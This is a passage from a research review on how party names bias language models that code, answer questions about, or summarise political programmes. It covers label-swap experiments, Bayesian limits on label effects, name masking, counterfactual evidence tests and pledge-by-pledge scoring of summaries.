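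The 22 points for human coders also come from a regression with separate starting points, so 45.6 is the matching figure for the models. The comparison is still not quite fair, because this kind of regression measures shifts relative to the random variation in the answers, and the same influence looks larger when the answers vary less. Ten people vary a good deal, while a model on its least random setting, with the majority taken over ten runs, varies very little.

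Averages over all statements avoid most of this problem. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix gives the spread between statements, which allows a rough conversion. On average, the Green label raised the human coders' share of "positive" answers by about 9 points, and the FPÖ label lowered it by about 6. The corresponding figures for the models are 13.9 and 15.9 points. The FPÖ label therefore still has a larger effect on the models than on the human coders, but the difference for the Green label is modest.

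The 2025 version compares the models with the coders one by one and finds a similar pattern. The Green label changed the judgements of the two Llama models more than it changed people's, but this was not true of the two OpenAI models. The FPÖ label changed all four models' judgements more than people's. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about 25 points more likely than people to call an FPÖ-labelled statement negative, although part of that gap existed without the label.

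### When the label is legitimate evidence

One could argue in the models' defence that a good reader uses the party label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers partly agree. Their example is "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which suggests one thing from a left-wing party and another from a right-wing one. If a model has learned accurate information about the parties, the label can make its coding more accurate.

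Bayes' rule gives a limit to how much a label should matter. In odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that a statement is pro-immigration, given only the party's name. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone who favours immigration is to write the statement than someone who opposes it. The posterior odds are the product of the two.

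Suppose that four in five of the Greens' statements on immigration are favourable and four in five of the FPÖ's are unfavourable. The prior odds that a statement is favourable are then 4:1 for the Greens and 1:4 for the FPÖ.

| Sentence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is favourable, Green label | Chance that it is favourable, FPÖ label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ambiguous | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Explicitly favourable | 20 | 99% | 83% |
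| Even more explicit | 100 | 99.8% | 96% |

When the party label on the ambiguous sentence changes, a perfectly rational reader changes their estimate by 60 points, and it would be unfair to call this a stereotype. On the explicit sentence, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, the same reader's estimate changes by only about 15 points. If a model's estimates differ by 40 points there, it has given the party's name more weight than these priors justify. A label effect on explicit text that is larger than a Bayesian reader's is the sign of a reputational stereotype.

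The limit depends on the form of the answer. A model that must pick the likelier of two answers should call the sentence with a ratio of 20 favourable under both labels, because 83% is well above half. Any change of answer on that sentence is therefore excessive. On a fully ambiguous sentence, the same model should change its answer every time the label changes. Forced choices therefore exaggerate label effects on vague text, which is another reason a model that always gives its likeliest answer can look more biased than a group of people.

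The limit also depends on the priors. On the regression's scale, changing the label from FPÖ to Green in the Austrian data multiplied the odds of a "positive" answer by about 6 for the human coders and about 140 for the models. A Bayesian reader with the priors in the table would multiply them by 16. To match the models, that reader would need priors of roughly 12:1 and 1:12, which means expecting 92% of Green statements to be favourable to immigration and 92% of FPÖ statements to be unfavourable. Those priors are strong but not absurd, and the models' consistency inflates the 140. The size of the overall effect is therefore not enough to show that the models stereotyped. To test that, a researcher would have to count how often each party's programmes favour immigration, and then look at the explicit sentences separately.

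Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer made this kind of split for the human coders. A party label moves a Bayesian reader's log-odds by the same amount whether the text is vague or clear. The probability moves much less for clear text only because it is already near 0 or 100%. On a scale of this kind, the appendix reports no significant differences in any of the label effects between clearly negative, ambiguous and clearly positive statements. The coders' behaviour is so far compatible with reasonable inference, although a test with so few statements could easily miss a difference.

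In the 2025 version, adding the FPÖ label led the OpenAI models to change more statements from positive to neutral than people did. This is the most suspicious result for the models, but it isn't conclusive, because some of the statements may have been only mildly positive.

Using the party label is harder to justify when the prompt tells the model to ignore the party. The label may well improve a guess about what the party meant, but a model that uses it despite that instruction has failed at the task, even if its answer is accurate.

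The Bayesian defence also weakens as texts get longer. Ten sentences that each double the odds that the party favours immigration multiply those odds by 1,024 if the sentences are independent. Sentences from one programme are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but even a much lower one would outweigh prior odds of 1:4. A reader of a clear, complete programme should therefore hardly need the party's name to judge its position.

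### Label swaps on newer models

The models in the Austrian replication date from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are out of date. Experiments on more recent models have swapped the names of politicians, nationalities and countries.

In the largest study, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put the names of 984 politicians into thousands of generated sentences and tested 16 models with public weights, including versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. They wrote the sentences so that the right label depends only on the text. For example, if financial disclosures show that X kept business ties secret, the right label is "conflict of interest" whoever X is. This comes close to the explicit-text test that the Bayesian account requires.

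The names still made a difference. Right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052 and centrist and left-wing ones +0.040, where positive scores mean more favourable answers. Donald Trump had the lowest score (−0.87) and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, the highest (+0.55). However, the scores are relative: they measure how far the model's probabilities for one name lie from the average for all names in the same sentence, in standard deviations. A model could give the right answer for every politician and still produce these scores if its confidence moved only from 97% to 99%. Bayes' rule permits small movements of that kind. The study is strong evidence that names influence answers about explicit text in a consistent direction, but much weaker evidence that this influence is larger than it should be.

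Larger models showed stronger effects than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076 on average), so scale alone did not remove the problem. But *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) found less bias in the larger models in both families where it could compare sizes. It tested seven models with public weights, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on invented war scenarios in which two countries swap the roles of aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. On countries in conflict or tension, OpenAI's larger open model averaged 2.87 and its smaller one 4.53. The two studies used very different tasks, and the larger model did well partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario.

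Abboud and colleagues also measured a baseline by rewording only the opening line of the prompt and leaving the countries unchanged. The judge still found an average unevenness of 2.54 on the conflict and tension scenarios, compared with 3.78 when the researchers swapped the countries' roles. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary variation between two long answers. A study that swaps party names on programme summaries would need the same kind of baseline.

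*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether four models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, judge a text by its source. The models rated 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. They agreed closely with one another when the source was hidden, but far less when the prompt named a source. All four agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

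In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 41 party programmes for the 2024 European election, sentence by sentence, on environmental protection and climate change. The prompt told the models not to infer a position from the party's name, but a header above every batch of sentences gave the party, its country and its group in the European Parliament. The Austrian results give little reason to trust such an instruction. The models ranked the parties much as experts do, which the parties' reputations could explain. They also rated the parties greener than the experts did, which would be less likely if the models were repeating reputations, though part of the gap may come from the scale's lack of a neutral midpoint. Corti and Siraj plan a run without the header, which they call the most direct test of prior knowledge.

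### Hiding the name

In masking, a researcher replaces the party's name with a neutral placeholder and compares the model's answers before and after. Replacing the name alone is rarely enough, because other details can identify the party. Peters and colleagues also replaced "we" and "us" in the party statements that they anonymised. In a full programme, a researcher would also need to mask leaders' names, slogans, mentions of sister parties, and boasts about what "our ministers" achieved. Benoit and colleagues masked only the finished summaries, which is too late because the party's name could already have influenced them.

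A masked text can still reveal its author. Abboud and colleagues measured this kind of re-identification for countries. To test whether their judge's scores depended on recognising the countries, they masked the scenarios and the tested models' answers and had the judge score them again. The full mask covered country names, words for the inhabitants, capitals, leaders and characteristic places, and it removed terms specific to one conflict. They then asked each judge to name the two countries from a list of candidates.

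With only the names replaced, their second judge, GLM-4.7, identified both countries in 45% of active-conflict cases. With the full mask, it and Claude each identified both in 10%. In a further 11%, Claude recognised the conflict but swapped the two countries' roles. Party programmes carry a milder form of this risk. A model may fail to name the AfD and still conclude that the text comes from a radical-right party, which is enough for it to apply most of the stereotype.

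A low re-identification rate is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. It also needs to be compared with chance, because a model that guesses at random from a list of four parties will be right a quarter of the time.

Masking can change answers for reasons unrelated to identity, because a placeholder such as "Country X" reads oddly. Abboud and colleagues measured this with pairs of fictional countries. A fictional country has no reputation to hide, so any change after masking must come from the placeholder or from noise. Claude's scores fell by 0.05 points for fictional pairs and by 0.25 for real countries in conflict or tension. The difference, 0.20 points on a scale of 0 to 15, is the estimated effect of knowing who the countries were, and it is negligible for the judge's overall scores.

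The results for individual countries were less clear. The judge also recorded which side each pair of answers favoured. In cases involving Israel, it judged that the pair favoured Israel 78% of the time when it could see the names and 50% when it could not. For the United States, the share fell from 79% to 54%. Either the judge had prior views about these countries, or it used legitimate knowledge that it could not use when the names were hidden. Abboud and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish these explanations.

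The same loss of meaning affects party texts. One of the Austrian statements lists education, language skills, work experience and family already in Austria as the main criteria in "the Green immigration model". With the party's name hidden, this may look like a list of hurdles. Another statement in the collection says that clear criteria, not arbitrary decisions and rigid quotas, should determine who may immigrate. Read together with that statement, the list looks more like a way of opening a closed system, and the word "Green" points a reader towards that interpretation. If a model's answer changes when the name is hidden, the model may have stopped relying on a stereotype, or it may have lost information that helped it interpret the text. This is less of a problem with whole programmes than with isolated sentences because the surrounding text explains more, but that text also gives the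 model more chances to recognise the party.

### Anonymised posts by Spanish party leaders

The most elaborate recent experiment combines masking with a label swap. For *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), Yeste, Greco and colleagues collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. They replaced the names of the leaders and parties with placeholders, then presented every post under four conditions, once with no author and once attributed to each of the three leaders, regardless of who wrote it.

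One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, read the posts while playing 791 different characters, each defined by a short biography and a set of values. Each character supported each post (+1), rejected it (−1) or stayed neutral (0). This differs from summarising a programme because it measures how a name changes a simulated reader's approval of a text, and approval can change even if the model understands the text the same way every time.

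All three names lowered support compared with the anonymous version, by 0.10 for Sánchez, 0.10 for Feijóo and 0.19 for Abascal. Characters on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least. On corruption, every group penalised every leader. The prompt never stated a character's politics, so Yeste and colleagues asked each character, in a separate session, to place itself on a left–right scale.

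The content of the posts often indicated who wrote them. For example, a post written on behalf of the government fits only Sánchez, the prime minister. A simple keyword check found that 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one of the names, and Yeste and colleagues say that it missed more cases than it caught. They did not test whether the model could identify the writers. Even without a name, the model responded to Abascal's posts far more negatively than to anyone else's, with an average score of −0.35, compared with +0.47 for Sánchez's posts. It may have scored them low because of their content or because it recognised the writer.

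Implausible labels also seem to have enlarged the effect. The penalty was between 0.07 and 0.09 when the name was the real author's and between 0.15 and 0.23 when the post clearly did not fit the name. This comparison is loose because the groups contain different posts, but the same problem can arise in any label swap. If someone puts the Greens' name on an FPÖ programme, the model may respond to the mismatch as well as to the Greens' reputation. Swaps between neighbouring parties, or on passages that several parties could have written, are easier to interpret.

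The experiment also shows how a name can evoke an outdated reputation. Yeste and colleagues compared the characters' order of preference with 48 monthly surveys of Spanish voters. Among right-wing voters, the order matched in every survey up to December 2024 but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as those voters warmed to Abascal. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. This timing is what one would expect if the names evoked reputations from before the cutoff, though it does not prove that the cutoff is the cause.

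### Invented party names as a control

An unlabelled text is an imperfect baseline because adding a label reveals both that a party is speaking and which party it is. In the Spanish experiment, every name lowered support, possibly because any attributed message reads as partisan. On the less divisive Austrian statements, GPT-3.5 became more negative under every party label and GPT-4o became less negative. These shifts have little to do with any particular party's reputation.

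Adding an invented party name to an unlabelled text measures the effect of attribution in general, and replacing it with a real name measures what the real party's reputation adds. Yeste and colleagues used invented names only to check what the model knew, not as authors of posts. They asked it 20 times each about the leaders, two made-up Spanish politicians and a meaningless code. It recognised the leaders every time and never recognised the others. Their experiment can therefore show that Abascal's name caused a larger drop than Feijóo's, but not how much of the 0.10 drop for Feijóo would have occurred with any name.

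Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put invented names into the texts. They placed 1,319 politicians' names in 450 sentences from European news stories and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. Each politician also had a fictional counterpart of the same gender, age and country. The fictional names made the answers more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. They still suggested a gender and an origin, however, and some inconsistency remained.

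Invented names can bring their own associations. Abboud and colleagues used fictional countries, including Aurelia and Ferrum, and 76% of the answers that favoured one of these two favoured Aurelia. They suggest that the sound of the names may play a role (*aurum* is Latin for gold and *ferrum* for iron). Even placeholders are not always neutral, as GLM-4.7's answers tended to favour one of "Country X" and "Country Y" over the other. Party names are harder to keep neutral, because words such as "freedom", "people's" and "green" hint at a political family. A researcher would do better to use several bland invented names, check that the model does not recognise them, and average the results.

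Given the AfD's programme under the party's real name, a model might write a ten-sentence summary with five sentences about migration. With several invented names the average might be three, and with no name also three. Attributing the programme to a party would then make no difference in itself, and the AfD's name would account for the two extra sentences. But if the model recognised the AfD's text behind the invented names, the party's reputation may have raised that average too, and its true effect would be larger than two sentences.

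## Changing the programme and keeping the name

The opposite experiment keeps the party's name and changes the text. A researcher might give a model a programme in which the AfD calls for more immigration, then ask for the party's position. If the model answers that the AfD wants more immigration, it must have used the text, but if it answers that the party wants less, it has probably relied on memory. Researchers call such a text counterfactual because it gives the party a position it does not hold.

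Besides reversing the relevant passage, researchers can delete it, make it vague, or add a second passage that contradicts it. Reversing the passage tests whether the model overrides clear text with memory, while the other changes test whether it relies on memory when the text gives no clear answer.

### Early experiments with false facts

The method comes from research on general knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates, numbers or places and replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the supporting text. In one example, the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the altered passage reported a declaration of war on Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original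 text, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that repeat the original fact and *p*ₛ is the share that give the substitute. A model that always follows the text has a ratio of 0. Versions of Google's T5 model repeated the original fact up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. The largest version had a higher ratio than the smaller ones.

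How a model learned to use documents made a large difference. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model trained to read many passages at once had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on one of the same question sets. The model relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error in the texts it gave models across 1,294 questions. One text gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, as 30 mg. Without the text, GPT-4o answered 20. It accepted 30 from the original text and 45 from an altered one, but returned to 20 when the text gave 3 or 300. The models generally followed a text less the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they had been in that answer. When their own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o adopted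 the error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

Wu and colleagues counted this as a failure, since a chatbot should not repeat a dangerous dose. But when someone asks for a summary of a programme, the model should follow the text. In *FaithEval* (2024), Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues told models to answer only from the context and scored them on whether they did. They had a language model write long passages supporting false claims, such as that wood is magnetic. According to a later review in *HalluLens* (2025), models often reverted to common knowledge in such cases. Ming and colleagues also removed the answer from other passages and asked models to reply "unknown". Accuracy across the 18 models was between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower than with the original passages, with the largest drop from 75.8% to 7.4%.

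### Results for newer models

By 2026, the leading models repeated false answers from a short text almost every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

The rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had first answered from memory and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. For the most popular subjects, they were only about 71%. A user who first asks a chatbot what the AfD stands for and then pastes in the programme creates a similar situation.

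Instructions mattered most. On a subset of 100 questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 always followed the false sentence when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude followed the false sentence 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%. With the same file attached, "Which tax policies are in this document?" and "What does this party want on tax?" could therefore get answers from different sources.

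Trivia is an imperfect guide to how models handle party positions, because these can change and a fact such as who directed a film does not. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflict between a text and a model's memory from conflict within the memory, which arises when the training data contain several versions of a fact. Changeable and disputed facts should produce the second kind, and party positions are often both. Earlier work cited by Jeripity Venkata found that models were less likely to follow a text that contradicted their memory when the fact was changeable. If that holds for politics, a text would override a model's memory of a party's position less easily than its memory of a film's director.

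The wording of a test can also change its result. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Rewording the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Every model became more likely to follow the false claim when a coherent passage supported it. Some small models appeared faithful to the text only because they had never learned the fact it contradicted, and several could not name the author of any book in the test.

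*ReCon* (2026) guards against this last problem by first asking the model each question without any documents and recording the answer, then choosing texts that contradict or correct that answer. For parties, a closed-book question should likewise come before the counterfactual text, because reversing a position that the model never associated with the party creates no conflict.

### Altered evidence about real parties

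Peters and colleagues applied these ideas to politics in July 2026. They took 485 party positions, 245 German and 240 Dutch, from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer for the 2025 elections. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash answer questions about each position, and instructed the models to use the context and to say so if they could not find the answer there.

The parties' rationales vary in length and style, so Peters and colleagues first had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each as a third-person passage of four to six sentences. Every passage opened with a bare statement of the party's stance, such as "CDU/CSU supports this measure". These passages were the baseline evidence, which they then altered in five ways.

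| Condition | What the model received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The party's position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage in the middle of four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | The opposite position, under the party's name | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage on the topic with no clear stance | 85% |
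| Contradictory | The party's position and an opposing one, both under its name | 80% |

The opposing passages came from other parties. To choose them, Peters and colleagues scored each stance as 1 for agree, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for disagree, and measured the distance between parties *P* and *Q* as the average gap over their *N* shared statements:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

If two parties give opposite answers to 12 of 38 statements, differ by half a point on 6 and agree on the other 20, their distance is (12 + 3)/38, or about 0.39. For a counterfactual item, the replacement came from the most distant party with the opposite stance, to conflict as much as possible with what the model had learned. For a contradictory item, it came from the closest party with the opposite stance, so that the conflict would be plausible. Some statements had no party on the other side, so 213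 of the 245 German items remained in these two conditions.

Three smaller models judged the answers by replying yes or no to up to 13 questions, and the majority decided. The questions covered faithfulness (accuracy and invented claims), impartiality (praise, criticism and changes of tone) and calibration (whether the answer was as certain as the evidence allowed). A condition's score is the average of the pass rates for these three groups. A definite stance passes in conditions where the evidence is clear and fails in those where it is missing, vague or contradictory.

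### One reversed position from text to verdict

One Wahl-O-Mat statement reads "Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily." The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, agree. They argue that Ukraine is defending Germany too, because Russia might attack other countries if Ukraine fell. The baseline passage opens with the CDU/CSU's support and then gives these reasons.

To reverse it, the researchers choose the party furthest from the CDU/CSU among those that disagree with the statement. Suppose this party argues that weapons deliveries are recklessly prolonging the war and that Germany must push for negotiations. The model then receives a passage that opens "CDU/CSU opposes this measure" and continues with the other party's arguments. The question still asks for the CDU/CSU's position.

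One possible answer, A, reports that the CDU/CSU opposes military support and prefers negotiations, but leaves out "recklessly". Another, B, reports that the CDU/CSU supports arming Ukraine, which is true of the real party, and does not disclose that this came from memory. Ten of the judges' questions apply.

| Judges' question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the position accurate to the passage? | Pass | Fail |
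| Is it free of invented claims? | Pass | Fail |
| Is it free of praise, criticism, loaded language and opinions stated as fact? (4 questions) | Pass on all 4 | Pass on all 4 |
| Does it keep the force of the party's rhetoric? | Fail | Pass |
| Does it commit to a stance? | Pass | Pass |
| Does it avoid hedging? | Pass | Pass |
| Does it avoid signs of outside knowledge? | Pass | Pass |
| **Score** | (100 + 80 + 100)/3 = **93%** | (0 + 100 + 100)/3 = **67%** |

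Answer B gets the party's position completely wrong and still earns two thirds of the marks, so a high average could include some answers from memory. In this case it cannot include many. Each answer like B would score about 30 points below the baseline average of 97%, so even if these answers caused the whole drop of at most one point, they would make up only about 3% of the total. The limit is even lower because the question about rhetoric accounts for most of the drop. Its pass rate fell by about 13 points in the counterfactual condition, and since it is one of five questions in one of three groups, that lowers the score by 13/15, or about 0.9 points. Unless the models improved on something else, they almost never replaced a clear reversed stance with the real one.

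This is good evidence that current models can follow a short text even when it contradicts a party's reputation. It would be stronger if Peters and colleagues had first asked the models for each position closed-book, as in *ReCon*, because some reversed passages may not have contradicted anything the models believed. But lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole result, since most models would have some idea where the CDU/CSU stands on Ukraine.

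### Missing, vague and contradictory evidence

The models did worse when the question could not be answered from the text. With no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74% because they often answered from memory. Those answers matched the parties' real stances 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, but these rates cover only the cases in which the models answered, so they are not closed-book accuracy rates for all 245 positions. Such rates overstate the knowledge of a model that answers only when it is confident.

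Language models also commonly answer without evidence on subjects other than politics. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 open-weight models the same questions with and without the key fact in the context. Most erred towards answering. Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as the Qwen model above, answered 28% of the time when it should have declined. This rose to 57% when it reasoned before answering, so reasoning made this model less likely to stay within the text. When the fact was present, it wrongly declined only 6% of the time without reasoning and 2% with it.

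For the vague condition, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each passage so that it no longer revealed a stance, using one of five forms of political evasion, such as calling for audits or making support depend on an unmeasurable condition. In the Ukraine example, the new passage calls peace in Europe a top strategic priority and describes diplomatic, financial or military support as a core task, but doesn't make clear whether the CDU/CSU is in favour.

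Peters and colleagues found that the German answers pointed out the missing stance only 61% of the time and added claims that were not in the passage 24% of the time. The average score of 85% makes these failures look less serious than they are because it includes impartiality, on which the models remained nearly perfect. The average for faithfulness and calibration must have been about 78%.

The models may have filled the gaps from each party's reputation, but these results do not establish that. Although the judges rarely saw signs of outside knowledge, they were asked only about knowledge that an answer stated or implied. If a model silently read the CDU/CSU's known support for Ukraine into the vague passage, its answer would pass on that question and fail on invented claims. The answer would also fail on invented claims if the model had simply misread the passage. A more direct test would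 check how often the stances that models read into vague passages match the parties' real ones. A match could still come from the text, since a passage that mentions self-defence may hint at the original position.

When given two opposing passages, GPT and Qwen often reported the position in the first and left out the second. Claude tended to mention both without covering either fully. In the German data, the first passage usually contained the party's real position, so the models may have followed either the position learned in training or the passage that came first. Presenting the passages in both orders would separate these explanations. In the Dutch data, the models did not favour the first passage.

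Peters and colleagues suspect that differences between parties depend on how much a model learned about them in training. Strong associations could explain why Qwen answered from memory especially often about Die Linke, a long-established left-wing party, and scored 28 points lower on it than on the other parties when the evidence was missing. Weak associations could explain why models given contradictory passages about the much newer BSW tended to miss the contradiction and merge the two positions into a compromise that neither passage contained.

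The account is plausible but too flexible. It can explain a poor score for either a famous party or an obscure one, and nobody measured how much the models knew about either. The CDU/CSU doesn't fit it well. Models should know a great deal about Germany's largest party, yet they did unusually badly with contradictory passages about it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say they inferred the role of prior knowledge from the pattern of answers. Closed-book scores for each party would make the account testable.

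### Softer language and hidden names

When the evidence was clear, the models' most persistent fault was reporting the right stance in milder language. In a long summary, this softening could make parties look more alike than they are. With reversed passages, the pass rate on the question about softening fell by 17 points for GPT and 9 for Claude.

Peters and colleagues attribute the drop to rhetoric that conflicts with what the model associates with the party. The drop may instead come from stronger language in the reversed passages. The most distant party on an issue will often be a radical one, so sentences from Die Linke or the AfD may have replaced the CDU/CSU's measured ones. Testing the reversed passages without party names would help decide between these explanations, but Peters and colleagues hid the names only in the baseline and vague conditions.

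In the German baseline, replacing the names with labels such as "Party A" reduced the softening, mainly for GPT. Softening fell most for the AfD and least for the centre-left SPD. Since the passages were otherwise the same, this suggests that the AfD's name led models to tone down its language. With vague passages, hiding the name slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties. The exception was the BSW, whose results got clearly worse for GPT and Qwen. But it had only 17 usable statements, so one changed verdict moves its pass rate on a question by 6 points.

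The gaps in softening between parties also narrowed when the models answered in English while the evidence stayed in German. Peters and colleagues see this as another sign that party associations depend on language. It could also mean that softening is harder for the judges to detect across languages.

The Dutch results repeat much of the German pattern. The three models rank in the same order, the same conditions are difficult for them, and Qwen again answers from memory more often about certain parties, here the Socialist Party and Geert Wilders's PVV. But hiding the party names does not reduce softening in the Dutch data, and switching to English reduces it only half as much as in the German data. Only the German data therefore support the finding about the AfD's name.

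It also depends on the least reliable measurement. All three judges agreed on softening in 76% of cases, and repeating a judgement gave inconsistent verdicts 18% of the time. Peters and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with human ones. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had also rewritten the passages.

The rewriting makes the passages more forceful. The Dutch Socialist Party's original rationale on registering demonstrators has three plain sentences: demonstrating is a basic right, everyone may attend, and the police may not record people arbitrarily. The rewritten version has six, in which the right becomes "inalienable" and the party "fiercely" resists surveillance. A model that drops "fiercely" is closer to what the party wrote, but the judges may mark it down. Across all the German passages, rewriting doubled the share of intensifying words. Peters and colleagues found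 almost no correlation between how much longer a passage became and whether its answer passed, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain the differences between parties. But it makes the overall level of softening hard to interpret.

### From six sentences to a hundred pages

The reversed passages are about the easiest texts a model could receive. Each has at most six sentences, deals only with the issue in the question and opens with the answer, so a model can do well by repeating the first sentence. Peters and colleagues warn against reading the near-perfect scores as evidence of general robustness. A hundred-page programme differs from these passages in ways that could lead the party's reputation to influence the model's answers again.

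The model has to find the reversed position. The noisy condition tests this only a little, because the model reads just five short passages, about 30 sentences in all. In a full programme, the relevant paragraph may be one of hundreds, and the heading above it may not match the user's wording. A model that misses the paragraph is in much the same situation as one given no evidence, and Claude and Qwen often answered from memory when they had no evidence. The question-answering models of 2022 also relied more on memory when their passages were less likely to contain the answer.

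The rest of the programme would also still fit the party's reputation, because changing the AfD's position on asylum leaves its leaders, slogans and views on the EU in place. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) studied partial changes of this kind. The researchers replaced names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones, then asked questions that required reasoning about the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of questions correctly with the real versions and 92.3% with the fully invented ones. When they replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half and then partly recovered, so mixtures of real and invented details were harder than fully invented texts. A programme with one reversed chapter is such a mixture, though encyclopaedia articles are a loose comparison.

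A partly reversed programme may also contradict itself. If the immigration chapter promises open borders but the budget chapter includes savings from fewer asylum seekers, a careful reader would suspect a mistake. A model that then reports the party's usual position may be giving a reasonable reading of the whole document. The researcher would have to reverse every passage on the issue before treating the answer as evidence of a stereotype.

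Real programmes are also often vague, sometimes on purpose, and the models did much worse with vague text than with reversed text. The comparison of clear and ambiguous statements showed that the party's name can affect the reading more when a sentence is ambiguous. Each test passage starts with a clear stance, which removes this ambiguity.

Asking a model about one stance also does not test whether it gives each issue the right emphasis. A model could correctly report every reversed position when asked and still give too much of its summary to the issue the party is known for.

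Finally, a wrong answer about a reversed programme need not come from memory. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 2% of Claude's wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented texts repeated the real-world fact. Agree-or-disagree questions hide this difference, because a model that misreads a reversed stance will usually give the party's real one by accident. Questions about details with many possible values are more informative. If a party's real programme promises a minimum wage of 15 euros and the researcher changes it to 17, an answer of 15 suggests that the model relied on memory, while an answer of 16 suggests some other mistake.

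## Summaries of whole programmes

A summary is harder to test than an answer about a single position. A model could draw every sentence of its summary from the AfD's programme but still choose the passages based on the party's reputation. Checking each sentence against the programme would not reveal this.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Added claim | The summary includes a promise to keep the debt brake, which the programme lacks. | Checking each claim against the programme |
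| Omitted claim | The programme has a chapter on railways, and the summary has nothing on them. | Checking each pledge against the summary |
| Shifted emphasis | Migration takes up 10% of the programme and 22% of the summary. | Comparing each issue's share of the space |
| Altered tone | "We will abolish the tax" becomes "the party favours tax relief". | Comparing the wording of matching passages |

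Researchers have mostly measured the claims that summaries add to their sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, produced by the AI features of three web browsers. GPT-5.5 compared each summary sentence with the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%.

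Xia and colleagues also read 880 of the sentences themselves. Most errors were imprecise wording or extra background, and the background tended to be true. Wholly invented claims made up less than 1% of all sentences. True background does little harm in a news summary, but a party's reputation could enter a programme summary the same way. GPT-4o, for example, tends to infer positions that a programme doesn't state.

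A high score on this test says nothing about omissions or emphasis, since a summary consisting of one true sentence would score 100%.

Summaries can soften or strengthen the tone of the original. The browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles got less engaging summaries. This resembles the softening that Peters and colleagues found in answers about party positions. Chatbots made claims stronger when they summarised scientific papers. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports a study of almost 5,000 summaries in which the chatbots drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases.

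### Scoring a summary pledge by pledge

To compare a summary with its programme, a researcher first splits the programme into pledges and the summary into single claims, then matches each claim to the pledge or pledges it reports. A claim that reverses a pledge does not count as a match.

Automatic scores that measure overlap in wording are a poor substitute for this matching. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. ROUGE-2, a common score that counts shared word pairs, gives 0.86 to a faithful summary, 0.58 to one that swaps John's and Paul's opinions, and only 0.07 to a correct one in different words.

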